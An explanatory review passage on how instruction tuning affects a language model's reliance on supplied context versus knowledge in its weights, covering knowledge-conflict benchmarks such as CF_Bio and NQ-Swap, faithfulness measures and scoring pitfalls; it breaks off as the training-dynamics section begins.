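# Whether instruction tuning improves the use of input context, and why benchmark scores can rise while faithfulness to the context falls

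## Instruction tuning, input context and knowledge stored in the weights

A large language model can answer a question using the text that the user supplies with the question or the knowledge stored in the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Often both lead to the same answer.

Suppose, though, that a user pastes in a short passage in which an earthquake destroys most of Kabul in 2030 and Afghanistan's government moves the capital to Herat. The user asks which city is the capital according to the passage, and the model answers Kabul.

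This passage appears in *Context-Parametric Inversion* (Goyal, Baek and colleagues, 2024), in one of 400 test questions on invented world facts that were generated with ChatGPT. The paper lists Herat as the answer from the passage and Kabul as the answer from memory. The question in the paper is only "What is the capital city of Afghanistan?", and Kabul is a defensible reply because 2030 is still in the future. Kabul is no longer defensible if the question includes the words "according to the passage". Goyal and colleagues also ran their tests with an added instruction to answer only from the supplied text.

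The context is the text supplied with a request, such as a passage, a table or a document from a search. Parametric knowledge is the knowledge stored in the model's weights, or parameters, which it can use to answer without any context. A knowledge conflict arises when the context supports one answer and parametric knowledge supports another. In such a conflict, the context may be correct and the model's stored answer wrong or out of date.

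Conflicts also occur with ordinary documents. *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (2024) compared the answers three open models gave without any document with the answers in the documents. For Llama2-7B, a Meta model with seven billion weights, the two conflicted on 54% of the items in the Natural Questions dataset and 82% of those in NewsQA. For the larger Mixtral-8x7B, the figures were 39% and 78%. Many of the models' conflicting answers were presumably guesses rather than well-learned facts, so these figures show how often the two sources differ but give little indication of how strongly a model favours its own answer.

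### What each stage of training rewards

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model receives long stretches of text, mostly from the web, and learns to assign a high probability to each next token (a word or a piece of one). Facts enter the weights because they help with prediction. For example, a model that has linked Afghanistan to Kabul predicts many sentences better. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens.

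The result is a base model, which continues text. Given a question, it may produce an answer or a list of further questions, whichever is the more likely continuation. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) note in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that the objective of predicting the next token on a web page differs from that of following a user's instructions. Much of what developers have done since follows the method they used to produce OpenAI's InstructGPT models.

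Its first step is instruction tuning, also known as supervised fine-tuning or SFT. The model now trains on pairs, each made of a request and a good response, and learns to reproduce the response. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 training prompts, with responses from hired contractors. Two years later Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, a fully published training recipe, used more than 939,000. The objective is still next-token prediction, applied to the response. If x is the request with any context and y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the good response, then

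loss = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + log p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) + …]

where p is the probability that the model assigns to the correct token, given everything before it. Training lowers this sum. A correct token at probability 0.9 adds about 0.11 to it, and one at probability 0.1 adds about 2.30. The formula contains no term for where a probability came from. If the correct response is "Kabul" and the context also names Kabul, the loss falls by the same amount whether the model read the name or recalled it.

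The next stage, preference training, uses comparisons between responses. Ouyang and colleagues used reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which contractors ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt. A second model, the reward model, learned to predict those rankings, and the language model then learned to produce responses that the reward model scored highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) leaves out the reward model. As *WildTrace* (2026) describes it, DPO trains directly on triplets of a prompt, a preferred response and a less preferred one, and raises the likelihood of the preferred response relative to the other. Both methods train the model towards the responses that a judge prefers. The judge may favour responses that stick to a supplied document, or may never check whether they do.

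Lambert and colleagues added a final stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes its own answers, a program checks them, and the model earns a reward only for answers that pass. The tasks were mathematics problems and instructions with precise constraints, such as writing exactly three paragraphs. None of the checks compared an answer with a passage that contradicts common knowledge, although the method would allow such a check.

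According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, developers working on reasoning and agents often skip preference training and go straight from an instruct model (a base model after instruction tuning and any later training) to reinforcement learning. The distinction between base and instruct models has also become less clear. Ettinger and colleagues added a "midtraining" stage of 100 billion tokens between pretraining and the later stages, and deliberately included instruction data in it. A current base model may therefore have been trained on many requests and responses before its instruction tuning officially starts, which complicates comparisons between the two.

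### Training examples with and without a context

Instruction data commonly has an instruction field, an input field and an output field. *Self-Instruct* (2022), an early method for generating such data with a language model, defines these three fields and allows the input to be empty. Any context goes in the input field. The example with context below uses a request from the illustrative prompts of Ouyang and colleagues, with a suitable response added. The example without context is from *alpaca cleaned*, a version of the Alpaca training data on the hosting site Hugging Face.

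| Field | With a context | Without a context |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Extract all course titles from the table below | What are the three primary colors? |
| Input | Calculus 101: Smith, Hall B. Art History: Paz, Hall A | (empty) |
| Output | Calculus 101; Art History | The three primary colors are red, blue, and yellow (the response goes on to explain the term) |

The model has to read the two course titles off the table, because they can't come from its weights. The input doesn't give the colours, so the model must supply them from parametric knowledge. Both examples are sound, and a useful assistant needs both abilities. Examples with a context tend to be the minority. Goyal and colleagues count around 30% in Alpaca. In the instruction-tuning data of Ouyang and colleagues, 27.4% of the training prompts were "closed domain", meaning that the response should contain only information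 present in the input.

### Attention in outline

A model uses earlier text through attention. Before it produces a token, it computes attention weights, which are positive numbers that add up to one and determine how much each token so far contributes to the next step. The model computes these weights afresh for every text, whereas its stored weights stay fixed once training ends. In the Herat case, attention to "Herat" in the passage makes that name a more likely answer, while attention to "Afghanistan" in the question can make Kabul more likely, since pretraining has tied Kabul to the country. The model computes attention in many units called attention heads, which are stacked in layers. *Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) traces the choice between the two sources to a small number of heads in the later layers, some of which favour the context and some the stored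 fact.

### Faithfulness to a text and factual accuracy

An output is faithful if it agrees with the supplied text, whether or not that text is true. It is factually accurate if it agrees with the world. When a passage correctly gives Kabul as the capital and the model answers Kabul, the answer is both faithful and accurate, but the answer alone doesn't show whether the model took it from the passage or from its weights. When the passage gives Herat instead, answering "Herat" is faithful but false, while answering "Kabul" is accurate but unfaithful. Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) give another example in *FaithBench*, a test of summaries. If the passage states that water has a smell, then "water is odorless" is true but counts as a hallucination because it contradicts the passage.

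An output can also be unfaithful without contradicting anything. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) show a news article about the race for mayor of London that never mentions the year of the election. One system's summary correctly gave the year as 2016, which came from the model's stored knowledge. Maynez and colleagues call such additions extrinsic hallucinations, and call distortions of material in the source intrinsic hallucinations.

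Estimates of how often such additions are true differ. In the human evaluation by Maynez and colleagues, over 90% of extrinsic hallucinations were wrong. Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, found that much of the unsupported content was consistent with world knowledge. Pretraining may partly explain why the share varies: among the systems Maynez and colleagues tested, those that started from pretrained weights had the highest proportion of true additions. So as parametric knowledge improves, a check for factual errors will catch fewer of the departures from the text.

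### Where the difference matters

Summaries are the clearest case, since a reader normally takes a summary as a report of what the document contains, but opinions differ on how strict to be. Maynez and colleagues accept additions from background knowledge if they are true and improve the summary. Bao and colleagues gave their annotators a separate label, "benign", for unsupported material that a reader would find acceptable. In 21% of the Claude 3.5 Sonnet summaries they tested, "benign" was the most serious label any passage received. The sample consisted of hard cases on which automatic detectors disagreed, so the rate for everyday summaries could be quite different. A lawyer who wants to know what a contract contains will not want added background even if it is true, though a sports reporter may welcome it.

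In question answering over retrieved documents, a search system fetches texts and the model answers from them. Organisations build such systems largely for material that the model's weights lack or hold only in a general form. The weights might contain the fact that refund periods are commonly 30 days, when the company's own policy allows 14. A customer told 30 days would have no reason to doubt it. Longer contexts may make such errors more likely. In the tests reported in *Harnessing the Unseen* (2025), as the context grew longer, models became more likely to rely on knowledge in their weights that conflicted with it.

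Facts also change after training ends, and supplying a newer document costs far less than retraining a model. This works only if the model follows the document instead of the answer stored in its weights. In *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) noted that their instruction-tuned model named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, though by their account Dodoma had replaced it in 1974. The error may come from old training text or from Dar es Salaam being the largest city. In either case, the user would want a current document to override it.

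Relying more on the context can make answers worse, because a retrieved page may be wrong or an attacker may have planted it. In those cases, the stored answer is safer. *Task Matters* (2025) found that pushing models towards the context can help on some tasks and do harm on tasks where parametric knowledge should prevail. It also found that a language model that grades other models' answers may be biased by its own parametric knowledge. Such a grader could mark "Kabul" as correct for the Herat passage. When the user has asked what the passage contains, however, the right answer is Herat even if the passage is wrong.

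Developers expect instruction tuning to help with this kind of request. If it does, it should raise context reliance, which is a model's tendency to give the context's answer when its parametric knowledge supports a different one. Goyal and colleagues found that context reliance rises early in instruction tuning and then falls. If they are right, we also need to explain how scores on the usual tests of general ability can keep improving while context reliance declines, since at least one of those tests has the model answer from a supplied passage.

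## Why instruction tuning was expected to improve the use of context

The expectation seems to follow from the training method. Goyal and colleagues, who came to doubt it, give the example of a user who supplies an itinerary and asks for the total price of a trip to Hawaii. The model can't have learned this user's hotel bill in pretraining. If it learns to answer such requests correctly, it must be learning to use the text it is given, and one would expect it to keep doing so when that text contradicts something stored in its weights.

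Written out as an argument, this has four premises:

1. Many training requests come with a text.
2. A correct response to such a request requires reading the text.
3. Training makes correct responses more likely, so it makes the model use the text more.
4. The habit carries over to cases in which the text and parametric knowledge conflict.

Many requests probably come with a text. About 30% of Alpaca examples have a context, and real users send such requests too. Among the requests that customers sent to OpenAI's early models, Ouyang and colleagues counted 6.6% for rewriting, 4.2% for summaries, 2.6% for questions about a supplied text and 1.9% for extracting information, which adds up to about 15%.

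The argument assumes that a correct response requires reading the text, and this assumption later proves weak. Goyal and colleagues imagine a training example that asks which country Lionel Messi plays for and supplies an overview of his career. The overview contains the answer, but so do the weights of almost any model pretrained on the web. If a model gives "Argentina" a probability of 0.9 without the overview, reading the overview can lower the loss on that word by at most 0.11. If the model gives the correct price of the Hawaii trip a probability of 0.01 without the itinerary, reading the itinerary can lower the loss by as much as 4.6. A training example can therefore include a text that the model gains little from reading, which may be why Goyal and colleagues saw reliance on the context eventually fall even in models they trained only on examples with a context.

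The instruction-tuning examples that require reading the context are mostly ones for which the model has no firm answer stored. They train it to use the text when it lacks an answer, but not necessarily to follow the text when the text contradicts a stored answer. Ordinary instruction data presumably contains few examples that would teach this.

### FLAN and InstructGPT

The early results nevertheless looked good. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) took a Google model with 137 billion weights, trained it on 62 existing datasets rewritten as instructions, and called the result FLAN. To test it on unfamiliar tasks, they sorted the datasets into clusters by type of task and trained a separate model for each test, leaving out the cluster being tested. The model tested on reading comprehension had therefore seen no reading comprehension datasets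 during its instruction tuning.

The model still improved on most of them. On MultiRC, which has questions about short passages, the score rose from 60.0 to 74.5. On DROP, where the answer often requires counting or arithmetic on the passage, it rose from 3.8 to 21.9. On SQuADv2, which includes questions that the passage doesn't answer, it rose from 11.1 to 40.9. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, stayed around 80. So something the model learned from other tasks carried over to answering from a passage.

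It is less clear that instruction tuning made the model better at reading passages. Scores also rose on questions that came with no passage, from 3.2 to 18.6 on Natural Questions and from 21.9 to 66.5 on TriviaQA. On SQuADv2, the untuned model reached 34.9 when its prompt contained three worked examples. These examples show the model what kind of answer the user wants without changing its weights, so most of FLAN's gain on that test could come from recognising the task.

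*The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* (Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych, 2025) gives some support to this reading. The researchers instruction-tuned 90 models and found that the tuned models' performance correlated with that of their base models when the base models had examples in the prompt. They argue that what a model can do after tuning still depends heavily on what it learned in pretraining.

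The InstructGPT results are more direct evidence, because contractors checked responses against the supplied text. On closed-domain tasks such as summaries, GPT-3 made up information that was not in the input 41% of the time, compared with 21% for InstructGPT. Scores on two standard reading tests fell over the same training. The table gives the results of Ouyang and colleagues for the largest model, which has 175 billion weights. "Zero-shot" means without worked examples in the prompt, and "few-shot" means with them. QuAC is a test in which the questions about a passage form a conversation.

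| Test | GPT-3 | After instruction tuning | InstructGPT (final) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, zero-shot | 64.3 | 57.7 | 59.9 |
| SQuADv2, few-shot | 69.8 | 65.9 | 69.9 |
| DROP, zero-shot | 27.5 | 15.8 | 15.2 |
| DROP, few-shot | 35.3 | 35.9 | 33.3 |
| QuAC, zero-shot | 42.6 | 45.2 | 41.6 |
| QuAC, few-shot | 45.4 | 48.8 | 47.0 |

In the results of Ouyang and colleagues, faithfulness rose while benchmark scores fell, the reverse of the pattern that Goyal and colleagues later found. Ouyang and colleagues called the drop in scores an "alignment tax" and reduced it by mixing pretraining text into the reinforcement learning stage. Without that remedy, the zero-shot score on SQuADv2 dropped to 43.7. The final model's few-shot scores are nearly level with GPT-3's, which suggests that it could still find the answers and had mostly changed how it wrote them. These tests score word overlap with a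 short reference answer, so an answer written as a full sentence loses points.

Instruction tuning can't be credited with all of the drop from 41% to 21%, because InstructGPT had also been through reinforcement learning. GPT-3 was also a poor baseline, since it often didn't treat a request as a request. One prompt in the paper supplies a news passage on unemployment claims and asks for two bullet points, one on a positive trend and one on a negative trend. GPT-3 continued the article, adding new statistics and a quotation from an economist, while InstructGPT wrote two bullet points. This difference alone presumably accounts for part of the improvement. However, InstructGPT's first bullet point suggested that recent job gains had been greater than in earlier months, when according to the passage the pace of gains had slowed. Even the contractor's response, the kind of text that models learn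 to reproduce, gave 860,000 claims instead of the passage's 866,000.

Later comparisons of summaries gave mixed results. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (2023) found that instruction-tuned versions of GPT-3 did best overall when the prompt contained no examples, while the largest untuned model often ignored the instruction. With five examples in the prompt, several untuned models were as faithful to CNN and Daily Mail articles as the tuned ones. *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (2025) compared 19 smaller models and found little difference between tuned and untuned versions, except in the Llama 3.2 series. The untuned versions were often more consistent with the article.

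*A Tale of Trust and Accuracy* (2024) reports a similarly surprising result for answering questions from retrieved documents. The base version of Llama 2 beat its instruct version by 9 points on Natural Questions and 18 on TriviaQA. The instruct version ran without its chat template, the markers that normally identify the user's text, so the comparison may understate its ability.

### Recalling new information from the prompt

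Much stronger evidence for the assumption comes from a task in which the form of the answer hardly matters. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) tests OLMo-2-7B, an open model whose developers published its weights after each stage of training. Each prompt lists pairs of a noun and an action word, such as "pilot: paint" and "baker: count", followed by distracting tokens and then "The task for pilot is:". The model is correct if it gives "paint" a higher probability than any other action word in the pool.

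The base model failed on 194 of 400 trials. After instruction tuning it failed on 58, after DPO on 49, and after the final stage on 48. Nearly all of the improvement came during instruction tuning.

Better formatting can't easily explain a change this large. The scoring only compares action words with one another, so a base model isn't penalized for rambling, and the prompt is an unfinished sentence, which suits a base model. Ravulapalli and Chadha also trained a probe, a simple classifier that tries to predict the correct word from the model's internal activations. Its accuracy was 79% on the base model and 95% after instruction tuning. The base model chose the right word only about half the time, so it seems to have encoded the information more often than it used it. Ravulapalli and Chadha caution that a probe doesn't show how the model normally arrives at its answer.

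The task is deliberately narrow. A companion paper, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), *Legible Failures*, describes a version in which each prompt has eight pairs, drawn from 47 nouns and 25 action words, and 64 random tokens as the distraction. The OLMo-2 trials may have used different settings, because the final model failed on 12% of them but on only about 6% in the companion paper. In both papers the program draws new pairs for every trial. Nothing in pretraining links pilots to painting, so no stored answer competes with the prompt, whereas in the Herat passage the well-learned answer "Kabul" competes with the text. Ravulapalli and Chadha note that they do not test recall of stored facts.

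The measurements also come only from the end of each stage, so these four checkpoints would not show whether recall peaked halfway through instruction tuning and then slipped a little. Recall can decline in later training. In a related model, Olmo-3-7B, accuracy with ten pairs fell from 59% to 51% over 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning on code.

### When the prompt contradicts what a word means

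An early sign that the assumption might be wrong came from a test in which the prompt conflicts with the model's prior knowledge. A prompt might contain 16 favourable and 16 unfavourable film reviews, each with a label, followed by a new review for the model to label. In the flipped-label version, every favourable example is labelled "negative" and every unfavourable one "positive", but the model's answer is still scored against the true label. A model that ignores the examples and relies on the ordinary meaning of the words therefore scores well, while one that follows the examples scores below 50%. A model that gets 80% with normal labels would get 20% if it followed the flip perfectly.

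*Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) applied this test to Google's PaLM models and their instruction-tuned versions, Flan-PaLM. With all the labels flipped, PaLM's average accuracy over six datasets fell as low as 31%, while no Flan-PaLM model scored below chance. Instruction tuning had made the models less likely to follow the prompt when it conflicted with their existing associations for the words.

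A second test replaced the labels with meaningless ones such as "foo" and "bar", so the model could learn what they meant only from the examples. Instruction tuning helped on this test, and the smallest Flan-PaLM beat the smallest PaLM by 9.6%. The paper concludes that instruction tuning makes models better at learning new labels from the prompt, but increases their reliance on prior associations even more.

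Instruction tuning may not teach models to rely on the examples in a prompt, because its data normally uses labels with their ordinary meanings. A model can often label a review correctly without using the examples. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that further training on tasks with arbitrary symbols as labels raised models' rate of following flipped labels from well below chance to about chance or slightly above, though the training included no flipped labels. This suggests that the earlier drop in following flipped labels came from the kind of examples used and is not inherent in fine-tuning.

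Newer models show much the same tendency, with exceptions. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) gave the base and instruct versions of Llama-3.1-8B eight examples with flipped labels. The base model scored 37.4% on film reviews and 34.6% on hate speech, while the instruct model scored 47.4% and 53.7%. The lower scores mean that the base model followed the flipped labels more. On one set of paraphrases the instruct model scored lower, but it also scored lower there with correct labels. An older exception is text-davinci-002, an InstructGPT model that fell from 90.3% to 22.5% when all the labels were flipped. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* reports this result but doesn't compare InstructGPT with GPT-3 to isolate the effect of instruction tuning, because instruction tuning may not be the only difference between the two families.

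Krishna Kumar's flipped-label prompts are also an unusual kind of context, because they tell the model to classify the sentiment of a review and then show it examples with plainly wrong labels. A model that keeps to the normal meaning of "positive" is responding reasonably to what looks like a mistake, just as it is when it answers "Kabul" to a question that doesn't mention the passage. The result therefore doesn't prove that an instruct model would override a document that the user has told it to follow.

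Learning from the prompt is a different ability from following the prompt when it conflicts with what the model learned in training, and training can improve the first while weakening the second. The gains on OLMo-2 and with meaningless labels are gains in the first ability. Goyal and colleagues did find that reliance on the context rose early in instruction tuning, as expected, but the evidence here shows only that instruction tuning can improve a model's use of context that doesn't conflict with what it has already learned.

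## How reliance on context is measured

Researchers measure reliance on context with knowledge conflicts, in which the context contradicts the model's memory. When the two agree, the output doesn't show which one the model used. If a passage gives Lyon as the capital of France, the answer "Lyon" must come from the passage, and "Paris" almost certainly comes from the model's memory.

Needle-in-a-haystack tests hide an invented fact in a long text. The model learned no competing answer in training, so these tests can't show whether it relies more on the text or on its training.

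For each conflict item, researchers also have to check how the model answers without the context. A model that never learned the original fact may follow the passage only because it has no competing answer.

These checks vary in strength. *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) kept only questions that a model had answered correctly when given the unaltered passage, so the model could have read the answer there without already knowing it. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (Du, Wastl and colleagues, 2026) also asked about each fact without any context and dropped those the model got wrong.

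In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) asked each model for an answer and some supporting background from memory, then gave it that background as evidence and asked again. On questions from the PopQA dataset, the open models Llama2-70B and Vicuna-33B changed their answers 2.3% and 16.6% of the time. Xie and colleagues dropped the questions where the answer changed, because the first answer had evidently not been firm. After all their filters, they had 9,544 PopQA questions for GPT-4 but only 3,787 for Vicuna-33B, so the two models' scores are based on partly different questions.

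A model's remembered answer can be false. In one study, a model answered that Martin Ransohoff produced the film *The Cardinal*, while the conflicting passage correctly named Otto Preminger. Most conflict datasets, however, pair a true remembered answer with a false context.

### The formulas

Goyal and colleagues check whether each output contains a given answer. For a set of N conflict items:

counterfactual accuracy = number of outputs containing the context's answer / N

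parametric accuracy = number of outputs containing the remembered answer / N

The two figures need not add up to one, because a refusal counts towards neither and an answer such as "The passage names Herat, but the capital is Kabul" counts towards both. Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, avoid the overlap by sorting outputs into four groups: those that give only the context's answer, only the remembered answer, both, or neither. They then divide the size of each of the first two groups by the total number of items.

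Pandere and colleagues use the contextual reliance rate, the share of conflict prompts on which the model follows the context instead of its memory. They kept only facts with one-token answers, which makes the model's choice easy to identify. As a check, they also computed the rate by comparing the probabilities the model gave to the two answers, and the results were within 2.6 percentage points of the original rates.

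Other measures ignore every output except the two competing answers. Longpre and colleagues defined the memorization ratio as the number of remembered answers divided by the number of remembered and context answers together. Subtracting it from one gives the normalised share:

normalised share = p(context answer) / [p(context answer) + p(remembered answer)]

Here p can be the share of items on which the model gives a particular answer, or the probability it assigns to that answer on a single item. If a model gives "Herat" a probability of 0.30 and "Kabul" 0.10, the normalised share for "Herat" is 0.75. The share is also 0.75 if the probabilities are 0.003 and 0.001, although the model will then nearly always write something else.

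*Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) points out another weakness of the memorization ratio. When a model may not know the original answer, a low ratio doesn't show whether the model prefers the context or has no other answer to give.

Du and colleagues use a context-following rate of the same form, but calculate it from pairs of yes/no questions. They give the model a statement such as "The capital of France is London", then ask separately whether Paris is the capital and whether London is.

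| Is Paris the capital? | Is London the capital? | How the pair counts |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Follows the context |
| Yes | No | Follows memory |
| No | No | Left out |
| Yes | Yes | Left out |

context-following rate = pairs that follow the context / (pairs that follow the context + pairs that follow memory)

Du and colleagues ask both questions because they found that models can be biased towards "no". If they asked only about Paris, a model that always said "no" would appear to follow the context every time. Its answers drop out of the calculation when both questions are asked.

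### When the measures disagree

A result can change direction depending on whether the measure includes items where the model's output contains neither answer. Suppose researchers test a model on 100 conflict items at two points in its training, and no output contains both answers.

| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Context's answer | 55 | 45 |
| Remembered answer | 30 | 20 |
| Neither | 15 | 35 |
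| Counterfactual accuracy | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Parametric accuracy | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Normalised share | 55/85 = 0.65 | 45/65 = 0.69 |

Counterfactual accuracy has fallen by ten points because the model refuses or gives unrelated answers more often, not because it relies less on the context. It gives the remembered answer less often than before, and when it gives one of the two answers, it gives the context's slightly more often. A user who wanted the passage's answer is still worse off, but the remedy is different from the one for reduced reliance on the context.

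Pandere and colleagues found that, on short false statements, instruct models were more likely than base models to give neither answer. For Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, the base version did this on 0 of 870 prompts and the instruct version on 48.

The normalised share can mislead too. A model that refuses 98 of 100 items and follows the context on the other two gets a perfect 1.0. It is therefore safest to report both counterfactual and parametric accuracy. If counterfactual accuracy falls while parametric accuracy rises on the same items, refusals alone can't explain the change. Goyal and colleagues plot both throughout training, so readers can check this.

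The same problem can affect a rise in counterfactual accuracy. Goyal and colleagues put every test question into the template of the instruction data, which a base model may never have seen. If the base model rambles and gives neither answer, its counterfactual accuracy will rise as soon as training teaches it to answer at all.

### Swapping names in real passages

The easiest way to create a conflict is to replace the answer in an existing question's passage. Longpre and colleagues used software to find answers that were people, dates, numbers, organisations or places. In the basic version of their method, a program then replaced every mention of the answer it found in the passage with a random answer of the same type from the dataset. In one edited passage on the First World War, the United States declared war on Taiwan, but the model still answered "Germany". Later researchers call the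 version built from the Natural Questions dataset NQ-Swap.

Swapping the answer in a passage leaves the rest unchanged, which often makes the result odd. In one example, the fashion designer Mary Quant guards the gates of heaven and keeps the "keys to the kingdom". Human graders found the answer grammatical in 84% of the swapped passages and 98% of the originals. Asked to mark the answer in the text, they chose the expected one in 82% of the swapped passages and 91% of the originals. A model that matched these graders would therefore miss the expected answer in about 18% of the swapped passages.

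Leftover clues also favour the remembered answer. Xie and colleagues replaced Washington D.C. with London in a sentence about the capital of the USA, but the sentence still mentioned the Washington Monument, and ChatGPT answered "Washington D.C." Goyal and colleagues raise the more basic problem that the software sometimes misses a mention of the original answer. The passage then contains both answers, and a model that gives the original one may have taken it from the passage.

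### Writing new passages

Xie and colleagues instead had ChatGPT write a new passage supporting the false answer. A second program checked whether the passage supported it, and was right on 99% of 200 examples they inspected by hand. Models followed these passages far more often than passages with swapped names. The researchers examined 50 of the remaining failures and attributed most to common sense that is hard to override or to passages that didn't directly contradict the remembered answer, so some of the apparent failures to follow the passages were due to flawed test items.

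A passage written specifically for a test can also be too easy. Goyal and colleagues found that most of these passages put the answer at the beginning. One begins with the claim that Néma is the capital of the Kingdom of France. A model could score well on such items by copying the first suitable name, without understanding the rest of the passage.

Pandere and colleagues compared two ways of presenting the same false fact. The short version is one sentence stating that Lionel Messi plays basketball. The long version adds that he is a professional player drafted into the NBA, then repeats the claim. Because the two versions differ in length, supporting detail and repetition, the comparison can't show which of these matters.

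The wording of a short statement also affects the measurement. Du and colleagues put each of 3,462 false facts into 19 forms. One form is "My brother believes the capital of France is London", and another begins "If Berlin weren't the capital of Germany". Neither form asserts the false fact. A model that still gives the true capital has read these sentences correctly, but its answer counts as following memory. An average over all 19 forms therefore mixes real failures to follow the context with sensible readings of it.

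### CF_Bio, CF_World_Facts and CF_Quotes

Goyal and colleagues built two datasets of their own to avoid these faults and took a third from an existing benchmark.

CF_Bio has biographies of 500 real people from fields such as art, politics, literature and science. They have a similar structure, so ordinary code can replace names and achievements without software that guesses where the names are. In one item, Enrico Fermi is born in Vinci in 1452 and paints the *Mona Lisa*. The question is who made the painting. The answer from the context is Enrico Fermi, and the answer from memory is Leonardo da Vinci.

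The code handles missed names but not leftover clues to the original name. Fermi's biography still mentions the *Last Supper*, Milan and the patronage of Ludovico Sforza, which all point to Leonardo, much as the Washington Monument points to Washington.

CF_World_Facts has 400 questions about passages in which ChatGPT describes invented events, such as Afghanistan moving its capital to Herat. Goyal and colleagues varied where the answer appears in the passage. One passage states that Iraq invaded Qatar in 1990, and the question asks which country Iraq invaded. A model that relies on the passage will answer Qatar instead of Kuwait, the answer it learned in training.

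This item has its own flaw, because the passage opens with the widely held view that the invasion of Kuwait triggered the Gulf War. A model that answers "Kuwait" may have taken the name from the passage, and a careful answer that explains the contradiction will contain both names.

CF_Quotes is the Memo Trap task from a benchmark of problems on which larger models tend to do worse. The model is told to end a famous saying with a different last word. In one item, it must write a quote that ends in "heavy" and begins "Absence makes the heart grow". A model that follows the context answers "heavy", while one that relies on memory answers "fonder".

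CF_Quotes has no passage, and its "context" is the instruction itself, so it tests whether a model can follow an instruction that goes against a strong habit. This is related to relying on a document, but a model could be good at one and poor at the other. CF_Quotes does avoid one ambiguity of the question-answering items, because the user has plainly asked for "heavy", whereas someone who asks for the capital of Afghanistan might want the real one.

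### Matching answers by string

Most of these measures depend on a program that looks for an answer in the output. With an exact match, the whole output has to equal the expected answer, apart from small differences such as capital letters. Longpre and colleagues used this rule, which classified "the astros" as "other" when the remembered answer was "the Houston Astros". Of 40 "other" outputs they inspected from their basic swaps, about a fifth were variants of one of the two competing answers.

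The choice of scoring rule can affect results more than any difference between models. *Writability and the Pathway* (2026) gave a model the correct fact in its context and scored 50 outputs. Only 2 were correct by exact match, but 49 were correct when the output only had to contain the answer. One output failed exact match because the expected answer was "1380" and the model wrote "In 1380."

The looser rule, which Goyal and colleagues use, errs in the opposite direction by counting an answer even when the model mentions it only to reject it. For the quotation item, "Absence makes the heart grow fonder and the suitcase heavy" follows the instruction but also counts as the remembered answer. Longer outputs have more room for both answers to appear, and Lou and colleagues search the first 256 tokens. They also had a blinded judge check their string matching.

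A shorter limit can cut off the answer. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) let the model write up to ten tokens, which an instruct model could use up on a polite introduction. As a check, the paper also compared the probabilities of the two answers directly, which avoids both problems. The two methods agreed closely. However, comparing probabilities can't detect a refusal, because it considers only the two answers.

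Xie and colleagues made each question multiple-choice, with the remembered answer, the context's answer and "Uncertain" as the options. This avoids the problem of responses that mention both answers and provides an option for refusals. But it also shows the model both answers, so the task differs from what a user would normally ask.

### Prompts that change the format

A prompt can change a score by changing how the model writes its answer. Canedo (2026) found this problem in a comparison from *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*. Canedo asked whether telling a model to use only the supplied facts makes its answers worse when those facts are correct. Six models answered 125 questions using facts from a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as linked entries.

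The strict prompt contained that instruction and also required a line beginning with "Answer:". The permissive prompt let the model use its own knowledge and set no format, so models generally replied in prose. The scoring program searched for the "Answer:" line and used the free text if there was none. It then measured word overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 1.

The strict prompt appeared to lower the score by 0.045 with the fallback on, and to raise it by 0.039 when the same outputs were scored with the fallback off. Both results were statistically significant. The fallback had recovered 76 answers, all from the permissive prompt, because the strict prompt always produced the line the program searched for. More data would only have made both contradictory results more certain, and Canedo reports that this scorer cannot measure the effect.

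A valid test would have to ask for the same output format in both prompts and use a scorer that parses all the outputs equally well. It would also have to test the instruction to use only the supplied facts separately from the instruction to list evidence, since the strict prompt introduced both at once.

Canedo also retracts an earlier finding that supplying facts made answers worse on questions that take three or four steps of reasoning. In that comparison, the models with facts had the strict prompt, while the models without facts could answer from memory. When both had the strict prompt, supplying facts raised the score on three-step questions by 0.268. The gain on four-step questions was 0.147, but there were only 12 of them and the result was not statistically significant.

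Comparisons between base and instruct models can have the same fault even if the prompt never changes, because instruction tuning changes how a model writes. A base model may give the answer and then continue with further questions, while an instruct model may put the answer in a full sentence or add a warning that the passage looks wrong. Counting how many outputs contain both answers and how many contain neither at every checkpoint would reveal many of these changes.

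## The rise and fall of context reliance during instruction tuning

Goyal and colleagues measured context reliance during instruction tuning and found that it peaked early and then declined. Comparing only the base model with the finished instruct version would not show this peak.

They trained three open base models with about seven billion weights each (Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B) on an instruction dataset for up to two epochs, or full passes through the data. Besides Alpaca, they used TULU, a mixture of public instruction data, and UltraChat, which contains conversations generated with ChatGPT.

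The researchers tested the model on the conflict datasets every 50 training steps. A step is one update of the weights, and two epochs of Alpaca take up to about 1,000 steps. In some runs they also used CF_Capitals, which asks for a country's capital after a passage of invented history.

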